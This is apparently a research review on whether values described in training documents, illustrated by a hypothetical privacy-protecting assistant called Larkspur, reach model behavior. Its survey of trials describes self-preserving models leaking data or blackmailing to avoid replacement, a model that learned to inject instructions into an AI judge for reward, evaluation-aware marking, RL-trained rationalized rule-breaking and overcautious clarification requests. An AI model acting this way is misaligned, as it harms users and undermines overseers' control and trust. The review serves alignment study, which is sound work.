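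The same preference that lets a model conclude that someone in Paris speaks French can therefore attach unwanted traits to a described value. Suppose Larkspur's training documents mention four other assistants that protect people's privacy and also refuse political questions. Once the model learns that Larkspur protects privacy, it may start to refuse political questions as Larkspur, although no document says that Larkspur refuses them. It may still tell the client about Dunne's appointment, despite having learned that Larkspur protects privacy.

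## What links must hold for a described value to reach a situation that does not name it?

Larkspur's developer wants the sentence "Larkspur protects people's privacy" to keep Dunne's clinic appointment out of an email to a client. The manager's request doesn't contain the word "privacy", and the training documents contain no emails by Larkspur. If the model uses this sentence the way it uses other trained facts, five links must hold between the system prompt and the email. Researchers have tested most of these links with facts about people and places, so the results on reversal and two-hop questions suggest which links are likely to fail.

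### Five links between a description and an email

| Link | In the office | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the description to be about itself | The system prompt names Larkspur, so the model should answer as the Larkspur of the documents | Forward, since the name comes first in both | Newly trained |
| It sees the task as a case of privacy | A colleague's oncology appointment is something a client shouldn't hear about | From example to category, probably common in both orders on the web | Natural |
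| It retrieves the value | "Larkspur" leads to "protects people's privacy" | Forward from the name, reverse from the situation | Newly trained |
| It derives an action | Protecting privacy here means writing only that Dunne is unavailable | Forward | Natural |
| It prefers that action | Leaving out the clinic wins over giving the client the full reason | Neither, since it depends on strength | New value against older habits |

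Retrieving the value is the hardest link to classify because either the name or the clinic appointment could cue it. The name works in the forward direction, but it appears in every prompt that Larkspur receives, and the documents probably describe Larkspur in many other ways too, so the name doesn't single out privacy when it matters. The clinic appointment points to privacy, but going from privacy to what Larkspur does about it reverses the training sentence.

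Two-hop questions avoid this difficulty because a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" identifies the fact to look up. Evans said in a 2023 talk that when a model reasons from memory, "it can be very difficult to know which facts to retrieve." Written reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because the model has to start writing about privacy before its reasoning can help.

Even fairly reliable links add up to an unreliable chain. If each of the five held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold

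0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent of the time.

The calculation ignores all the other ways a model could produce the same email. A model that has never read about Larkspur may still leave out the clinic, because most people writing to clients would leave it out.

### Three ways to describe the value

The developer's wording of the description partly determines how many links are new and which direction they run. Nobody has tested the following three versions against each other, so the expected results are inferences from experiments on facts and invented chatbots.

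The name in "Larkspur protects people's privacy" appears in every system prompt, so the model goes from name to value, as it did in training, and should be able to state the value almost every time. To apply the value to the email, the model must also combine this new fact with what it learned about privacy in pretraining, and Llama combined facts in that way only about a fifth of the time. An older association may also interfere, as in Shi's experiments. For Larkspur, that is probably the association with an ordinary helpful assistant, who gives clients a full answer. Without written reasoning, the sentence would probably change some emails, but not most of the ones it should.

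The prediction also depends on the name. If the developer sells the same model under another name, the prompt no longer contains the name used in the description. Claude answers differently about "Claude" and about "you", which shows that a model may not apply the description under the new name.

"Refuse when a file holds health records" puts the condition last, so training on it strengthens the step from refusing to health records. In the office, the model reads the calendar first and needs the opposite step, from the health record to the refusal. Llama-1 models followed instructions with the condition last less than 7 percent of the time, so the sentence alone should have almost no effect. Adding the name at the front could teach the model to refuse too often, because in "Larkspur refuses when a file holds health records", "refuses" comes right after the name.

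The developer can easily fix the word order by writing "When a file holds health records, Larkspur refuses." The reordered sentence must keep the original meaning, since a model shouldn't conclude that every file Larkspur refuses to share holds health records. Paraphrases by a language model will usually include both orders anyway. Evans gave this in his talk as a reason to use them, but in an online discussion of the reversal curse he doubted that varied word order alone explains why paraphrases help so much.

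A described value is least likely to reach behavior when the documents give it only as a label. If one document states that Larkspur follows the Alder Rule, and another states that the Alder Rule keeps personal details from outsiders, the model has to combine two newly trained facts. With invented couples, four models stayed at chance on such chains unless they wrote out the steps. In the chatbot experiments, models that had to go through the company name scored close to zero on most tasks. The Alder Rule should therefore have almost no effect on an email that the model writes without working through the steps first. Defining the rule wherever its name appears would be safer.

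### The same fact in another wording

Retrieval can fail even when the order of the words stays the same. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 invented capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals in several wordings and averaged the results over eight runs:

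| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, according to the test in the first row. But one of them could not produce any of the capitals after a dash and a colon, and its score stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the statements. The difference must come from the first stage, before either copy was trained on the new facts.

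The 97.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the request "- Capital of X:", though never seen in training, differs from one of the five practiced forms only by a dash. The earlier practice helped much less on the last two requests in the table, which share no pair of adjacent tokens with the practiced forms.

The practice taught the model something largely independent of the facts. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, the model still answered the list request 64 percent of the time for the new facts. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, it answered 90 percent. Varied practice also helped larger models. Without it, Llama-3.2-1B answered 5 percent of the list requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60 percent, and with it both answered 99.7 percent. Qwen had apparently learned something about such lists in pretraining.

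The words just before the answer mattered most. Putting thirty tokens of unrelated text in front of the request made little difference, but ending the list request in "is" instead of a colon raised the first copy's score from 0 to 95 percent. Jang and colleagues traced this to the hidden state at the last token of the request. When they replaced the state from the failing list request with one from the statement, accuracy rose from 0 to 96 percent, and the opposite swap lowered accuracy on the statement from almost 100 to 2 percent. States taken from a question about another country, or about a currency, worked nearly as well. Those states carried no information about the capital, so the replacement must have changed whether the model used what it had stored.

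The researchers could also change the outcome during learning. In one version of the second stage, they kept the training sentences the same but pushed the model's state before each answer toward the state that another form of request produces. Afterwards, without any push, the model completed "The capital of X:" 94 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent after a random push of the same size.

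These results suggest that a situation is a poor cue for a described value unless the model has practiced with similar situations. Larkspur is replying to a request about a meeting, which looks nothing like a sentence about protecting privacy. If replacing "is" with a colon can block a fact that the model otherwise recalls almost every time, an office email seems a much more distant cue. This extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and from facts that they must reproduce exactly.

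More encouragingly for developers, training a model on some facts in varied forms can help it use other facts it has only seen stated. When 5 percent of the new capitals appeared in the five forms, the model answered the list request for 38 percent of the capitals that had appeared only as statements. When the same share appeared as reworded statements, it answered 0.3 percent. A thousand rewritten articles about Larkspur may be closer to the reworded statements, since they are all descriptions. Developers with a small budget might do better to show the model acting on other described values in realistic tasks, and then only describe the new one. In the Pangolin experiments, example replies from other chatbots helped the largest GPT-3 in the same way.

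### A rule whose condition the prompt leaves out

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, taught a model a rule that applies only in a certain kind of situation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about an invented model family, X100, whose members put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. After this training, the model used the sign but first reasoned at length about whether it was under evaluation. The researchers then trained it on examples with that reasoning removed, so that it would apply the rule without writing out the steps. These are the shares of answers that contained the sign:

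| Test | Prompt names the model as X100 | Prompt also states that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Harmful tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agent scenarios about misconduct | 0.2% | 0.4% |

On the exam questions, the model applied the rule even though the prompt never mentioned an evaluation, so a described rule can affect behavior in a situation that doesn't name its condition. This happened partly because the second-stage examples included benchmark questions answered with the sign.

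The other rows show two different breaks in the chain. With harmful requests, the model knew the rule and could apply it, but it rarely recognized the request as a test unless the prompt identified it as one. With the agent tasks, even identifying the test in the prompt hardly helped, so the model must have failed to retrieve the rule or act on it. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the format, which differs greatly from the benchmark-style prompts in the training examples. Larkspur's task also involves tools, a calendar and an email, and it requires something harder than adding a symbol that doesn't conflict with the request.

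### A tendency instead of a lookup

The chain of links assumes that a model stores a value as a fact and looks it up. A value might instead work as a lasting tendency, as when a discreet person keeps a secret without first recalling a rule. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. Pretraining teaches the model the characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. On this view, a sentence about the Assistant is evidence about its character, much as an example of its behavior would be.

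On this view, training on "Larkspur protects people's privacy" makes the model write Larkspur as a discreet character, who would leave the clinic out of the email. The model would not have to retrieve the sentence or derive an action from it, but it would still have to answer as Larkspur, and its tendency toward discretion would have to outweigh the manager's request.

Marks and colleagues cite two experiments with descriptions. The first, on the Pangolin chatbot, is weaker support than they suggest, because only some prompts got GPT-3 to answer in German. In the second, researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, only during evaluations. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own model of AI assistants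 is.

Studies of the networks also support the idea of a tendency. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, and Wang and colleagues could make a model cautious with one fixed vector. But some of their work depended on a name. They trained Gemma 3 on the distances between real cities and a city with a codename, such as "City 12345", and tested whether the model could then identify the city. For this task they added the vector only where the codename appeared. When they used an adapter in every layer instead, the model did almost no better than chance at such inferences. An adapter in a single well-chosen layer did better, probably because it memorized less of the training set. Ordinary training on documents adjusts every layer, so it may also lead a model to memorize sentences about Larkspur with little change in its character.

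The idea fits some values better than others. A general trait such as discretion can affect every reply, but "refuse when a file holds health records" applies only under a condition, and a constant push toward refusing would act even when that condition isn't met. A label such as "the Alder Rule" doesn't evoke a familiar character.

### Old concepts

A second reason to doubt the comparison with invented facts is that the concept of privacy isn't new to the model. In a comment on Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, gwern argued that reversal failures hardly matter in practice because the web covers the questions people care about.

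This argument works well for the links that rely on the concept. People have written about privacy and medical appointments in every order, so a model should easily get from an oncology clinic to privacy. In Wang, Xiong and Shu's tests, the hidden states distinguished proper from improper disclosures almost perfectly. The argument doesn't apply to the sentence about Larkspur, because the developer was the first to write it.

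Even a concept the model already has may be split across several features. In the same discussion, another commenter, leogao, suggested that a model that seems to have a concept of human happiness might instead have separate features for text with a positive tone, for descriptions of happy people, and for actions that would make people happy. If privacy works like this, training could link "Larkspur" to the feature for talk about privacy, while the calendar entry activates a different one. Nobody has tested this for described values, but it would help explain a finding that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites from earlier work, that documents improve later generalization when they explicitly connect concrete behaviors to the value behind them.

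### How much a small shift can do

To answer a question about a capital, a model has to rank one name above thousands of others. To protect Dunne, it only has to become somewhat more likely to write "unavailable". The statements about medical advice in *Tell, don't show* multiplied the odds of the recommended reply by about 1.8. Suppose a description of Larkspur had the same effect. An exact name with a chance of 1 in 2,000 would rise only to about 1 in 1,100. But Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5 percent of role-play scenarios. If it were equally undecided in each of them, the odds of a leak would be 0.739, and the same shift would cut them to

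0.739 / 1.8 ≈ 0.41, or a leak in 29 percent of scenarios.

A shift too weak to produce a name could therefore prevent almost a third of the leaks. However, the assumption about the scenarios is generous, because a small shift changes little if the model almost always leaks in some scenarios and almost never in others.

The argument also requires training to produce at least some shift in the right direction. A co-author of the reversal paper wrote in the discussion under Berglund and colleagues' post that, even where a relation can't be reversed, a model that reads "A mothered B" would benefit from associating B with A, since other sentences are likely to connect them. Yet in the tests behind *The Reversal Curse*, the right name was no more probable than a random one. A developer who writes the condition last therefore can't rely on even a small effect in the right direction.

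A small shift meets the most resistance in the preference for the discreet email, because a model's habit of answering a manager's question fully is old and strong, and Jose and Stastny found that documents add new associations more easily than they override old ones. Later training can amplify a small shift, as an experiment in Evans's 2023 talk shows. His group trained a Llama model on documents stating that a chatbot can get a high score from an AI judge by slipping it an instruction, a trick called prompt injection. Asked to write film reviews for a score, the model tried the trick 4 percent of the time, while a model without the documents never did. Reinforcement learning with the score as reward then quickly made the trick its usual reply, although the model never used it when the prompt specified a human judge. Similarly, a description that changes one of Larkspur's emails in 25 could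 become a habit if later training rewards discretion, and its effect could disappear if later training rewards full answers.

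## How far have described values carried into behavior in laboratory trials?

Asking a model about a described value can show whether it knows the value, but checking whether it acts on the value takes a different test. In 2026, several groups ran both kinds of test on the same models. The gap between knowing and acting was widest in a small experiment by Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, which used rules about triples of whole numbers. After 20 passes of training on a sentence stating a rule, Qwen3-8B could recite the sentence perfectly, but it scored only 0.50 at judging which new triples fit the rule, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the rule in its prompt, it scored 0.85.

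Saka also taught the rules through behavior. The model first judged a set of triples with the rule in its prompt, then learned through training to give the same judgments without it. After 100 rounds it scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule in the prompt. One sentence repeated 20 times is a poor substitute for thousands of varied documents, and in the Pangolin experiments, too, identical copies taught almost nothing until paraphrases replaced them. Still, Saka's result shows that a model can recite a rule perfectly without applying it at all.

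### Documents before conversations

The most encouraging results come from model spec midtraining. In this method, Li and colleagues first trained models on documents about a model spec, which describes how the developer wants its model to behave, and then trained them on conversations.

Li and colleagues tested whether documents explaining a model's preferences could change how it generalized from the same conversations. They wrote two specs with the same preferences among cheeses. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural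 questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalized less well.

Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment on six models and measured how much the combination added:

added effect = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(conversations only) + T(neither)

T is the model's score for the trait. The added effect is zero if documents and conversations contribute separately, and positive if the conversations draw out a value that the documents described. It was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed an added effect of 0.16 for the American value and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed 0.20 for affordability and almost none for the American value. The researchers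 trained each combination only once and could not obtain all of the original data, but a dependable effect should not vary this much between models.

Li and colleagues also tried a more serious behavior. In their agent test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has the chance to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations were single exchanges without any tools, so the test differed greatly from them in format. The researchers behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* later ran the test again on the models that Li and colleagues had released. These are the shares of misaligned actions in both sets of results:

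| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, rerun | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then these conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Li and colleagues report that documents alone also fell far short of the combined result. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the effect came from the conversations, and in the rerun the documents brought a further reduction of only three points.

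Training on 41 million tokens of documents also cut the number of conversations needed for comparable results, to about a fortieth for Qwen2.5 and about a tenth for Qwen3. When Qwen3 was trained on the largest amounts of conversations with written reasoning, it took almost no misaligned actions with or without documents. A harder test would be needed to find out whether documents teach anything that enough conversations would not.

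### Stories about other AIs

A developer could also describe how AI systems in general behave, and hope that the model takes after them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test this. They wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, taken from articles and similar sources, they generated thousands of documents apiece, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. In each, an AI in a similar scenario chose one action and the text explained why it had avoided the other. About 1 percent of the training data consisted of these documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

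| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions from textbooks, without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained with aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

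The drop on the textbook questions means that the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But the test is easy, because it describes both actions and the model only has to recognize which one an AI assistant would take. It never has to notice that a situation calls for a choice. All the models had also been trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extended the idea to a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

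On the multiple-choice questions, the copies finished in the expected order, though closer together than in the smaller models. The order did not hold up further from the documents:

- In seven tests in conversation, the copy with aligned stories did about as well as the copy with misaligned stories on five. It was less willing to blackmail someone, but it did worse on a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs. Both copies did as well as the third copy or better.
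- In agent tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly.

If the models had been imitating the AIs in their documents, stories of misbehavior should have made them behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories may make alignment more prominent, whatever the AI in the story does. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and they say 340 million tokens may have been too few.

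Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic obtained a better result by training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories of AIs that act in line with it, and then on general conversations. The blackmail rate in a test like Li and colleagues' fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not deal with blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded right answers in mathematics and code.

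### Gemini learns the list first

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits. They first trained it on documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, that describe a world in which Gemini has the traits. They then trained it on conversations in which the assistant shows them. To measure the model's knowledge of the traits, they asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list. They measured behavior in situations very different from the training conversations. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, pressed it to agree.

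The early versions trained on documents could name more of the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Training on documents taught the model what the traits were much better than training on conversations did, but training on conversations improved behavior on every test. In the later versions, documents helped on most of the behavioral tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. These results took many weeks to reach, and during that time training on documents often severely damaged the model's general abilities.

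In one of the failures, Gemini learned a behavior without its condition. The researchers wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and they wrote training conversations in which it did so. Gemini then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" They suspect that documents can have the same effect, and that a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X then Y" learns "always do Y".

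This can happen because, if condition X holds in every training example, a model that always does Y has the same loss as one that does Y only when X holds. Suppose every document about Larkspur describes an occasion when privacy was at stake. A model that treats all requests as private matters would fit those documents just as well, and might refuse to tell the client even the new time of the meeting. The researchers got their best results from a fuller description that also covered when not to follow a trait and how to weigh one trait against another, but they did not test that change by itself.

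### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers want documents to cover situations they have no demonstrations for. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, from September 2026, tested this with an invented sea-trading world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The documents taught a charter with seven clauses that can decide which crew is chosen. One excludes a crew that has already made three voyages that week. Later fine-tuning demonstrated five of the clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents.

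All the models followed the five demonstrated clauses, including those not trained on documents about the charter. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Some of the documents worked through cases involving these two clauses. Replacing those documents with general descriptions shrank the gain in both models, so part of it had come from the examples rather than from description.

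The result was worse in a second experiment, where the documents described an imaginary programming language, Python 4. The fine-tuning demonstrated four of the eight tested rules, and as it went on, the models followed the other four less and less. One possible reason is that programs that never use a rule are evidence against using it.

### Training that pulls the other way

In the same sea-trading world, a little contrary evidence greatly weakened a description's effect on behavior. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens, either about clerks who follow the charter or about clerks who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles picked the same crew. When the principles later disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 percent of the time. When the researchers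 changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favor the opposite principle, those rates fell to 13 percent and 46 percent. In conversation, the charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

Li and colleagues' agent test showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. When 2 percent of the conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took misaligned actions 31 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65 percent if it had not. When 20 percent of the conversations contradicted the spec, the model trained on the documents returned to its starting rate of 67 percent.

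Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without any contradictory example. In the sea-trading world, after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous cases, a Gemma 4 model that had read about the charter was 34 points more likely to follow it than a model that had not. After reinforcement learning on the same cases, without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model could reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

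Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded a model directly for breaking its rules. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution through documents, conversations and reinforcement learning. The model adopted the constitution's preferences, almost always choosing American companies and the listed cheeses. But its behavior did not improve in an agent test like the one Li and colleagues used, and got slightly worse with two of the three versions of the constitution.

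The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests and the models with a constitution to 60 percent. After 120 steps, the rates were nearly the same. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned the behavior about as slowly as the other models with a constitution, so the delay did not come from that rule. The training had not erased the constitution from these models. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument before 34 percent of its harmful answers.

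Descriptions have worked better when they attach a meaning to something new. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added an invented token to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. Their training documents described the token as marking a special mode in which AIs may behave unsafely for research, while behaving normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. This agrees with Jose and Stastny's conclusion that documents add associations more easily than they override them. But the effect was not robust in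 models of 30 and 550 billion weights. Most of the documents also contained sample transcripts, so they demonstrated the behavior as well as describing it.

### What differed between the trials

Five of the trials used agent tests, which come closest to Larkspur's work in the office:

| Trial | Whose behavior the documents described | Reasons given | Training afterwards | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
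| Li and colleagues | The model's own | Yes | Conversations that follow the spec | Misaligned actions down from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's and fictional AIs' | Yes | General conversations | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's | Yes | Conversations that show the traits | Better on most tests |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs' | Yes | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No significant difference |
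| Khursheed and colleagues | The model's own | In some versions | Conversations, then rewards for following the rules | No improvement |

Describing the model itself seems to help. The only trial in the table that relied entirely on descriptions of other AIs found no effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one agent test under the name Claude than under randomly chosen names, as one would expect if a model has to recognize that a description is about itself for it to affect behavior. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* described the model's own behavior and reported no gain.

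Studies disagree on whether explaining the reasons behind rules improves behavior. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own policies to justify a harmful action 20 percent of the time when its spec gave bare rules, 12 percent when the rules were more detailed but still unexplained, and 2 percent when the spec explained the values behind them. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they trained Claude on demonstrations. Examples in which the assistant only avoided the misaligned action lowered misalignment from 22 to 15 percent, while examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between three constitutions, one with bare rules, one that justified the rules by the constitution's own authority and one that derived them from American interests. Their reasons may have been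 poor, since "avoid harm" follows awkwardly from America's lead in AI. The stories that OpenAI used also gave reasons.

Demonstrations have the most consistent support. In the sea-trading world, demonstrations alone taught a clause, while documents alone did so unreliably. The main exception is Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail result, because the conversations that followed were not chosen to teach the constitution. Even there, many of the stories showed an AI making decisions and described its thinking. The trials also used different models, amounts of text and later training, so comparing them can suggest what matters but can't settle it.

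### A control for word order and chaining

None of these trials isolates the effect of reversal or chaining on whether a described value reached behavior. Language models wrote the documents in many styles and wordings, so the condition probably came before the behavior in some sentences and after it in others. Most of the tests let the model reason in writing, where it can combine facts that it can't combine silently. A model that failed may also have recalled the value but acted on a different preference, as the clerk that quoted the charter seems to have done.

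A trial that could tell these apart would begin with rules that no model has reason to follow or resist, for example that Larkspur ends its reply with a number when a message mentions a ferry. Each rule would appear in one of several forms, with the same amount of text for each:

| Form | Sentences in the documents |
|---|---|
| Condition first | "When a message mentions a ferry, Larkspur ends its reply with a number." |
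| Behavior first | "Larkspur ends its reply with a number when a message mentions a ferry." |
| Both orders | Half of each |
| Label | "When a message mentions a ferry, Larkspur follows the Alder Rule." In separate documents: "The Alder Rule is to end a reply with a number." |

A program would have to check the word order, because a language model asked for paraphrases will change it. Assigning the rules to the forms at random, and rotating them between training runs, would keep an easy rule from favoring one form. The model would see demonstrations of some other rules and none of these. The researchers would then ask it to state each rule, give it messages with and without ferries, and score

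effect = P(number | ferry) − P(number | no ferry)

The subtraction reveals when a model has learned to end every reply with a number. A copy trained on unrelated documents would set the floor, and a copy with the rules in its prompt would set the ceiling.

If word order matters, the behavior-first rules should have a much smaller effect than the condition-first rules, and writing the rules in both orders should restore the effect. If chaining matters, the label rules should fail when the model answers immediately and work when it can reason in writing first. If the model can state every rule but the effect is equally small for all the forms, something else is the cause, perhaps that the model fails to connect a real message with the condition.

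The nearest existing experiments are from 2023, when Berglund and colleagues reversed the order of instructions for Llama-1 and referred to Pangolin by its company's name instead of its own. They fine-tuned the models on short statements rather than midtraining them on documents. A modern version could also repeat every form with a rule that makes the model less helpful, such as leaving out a detail that the user asked for. Comparing the two sets of rules would show how much of the remaining failure comes from habits the model already had.
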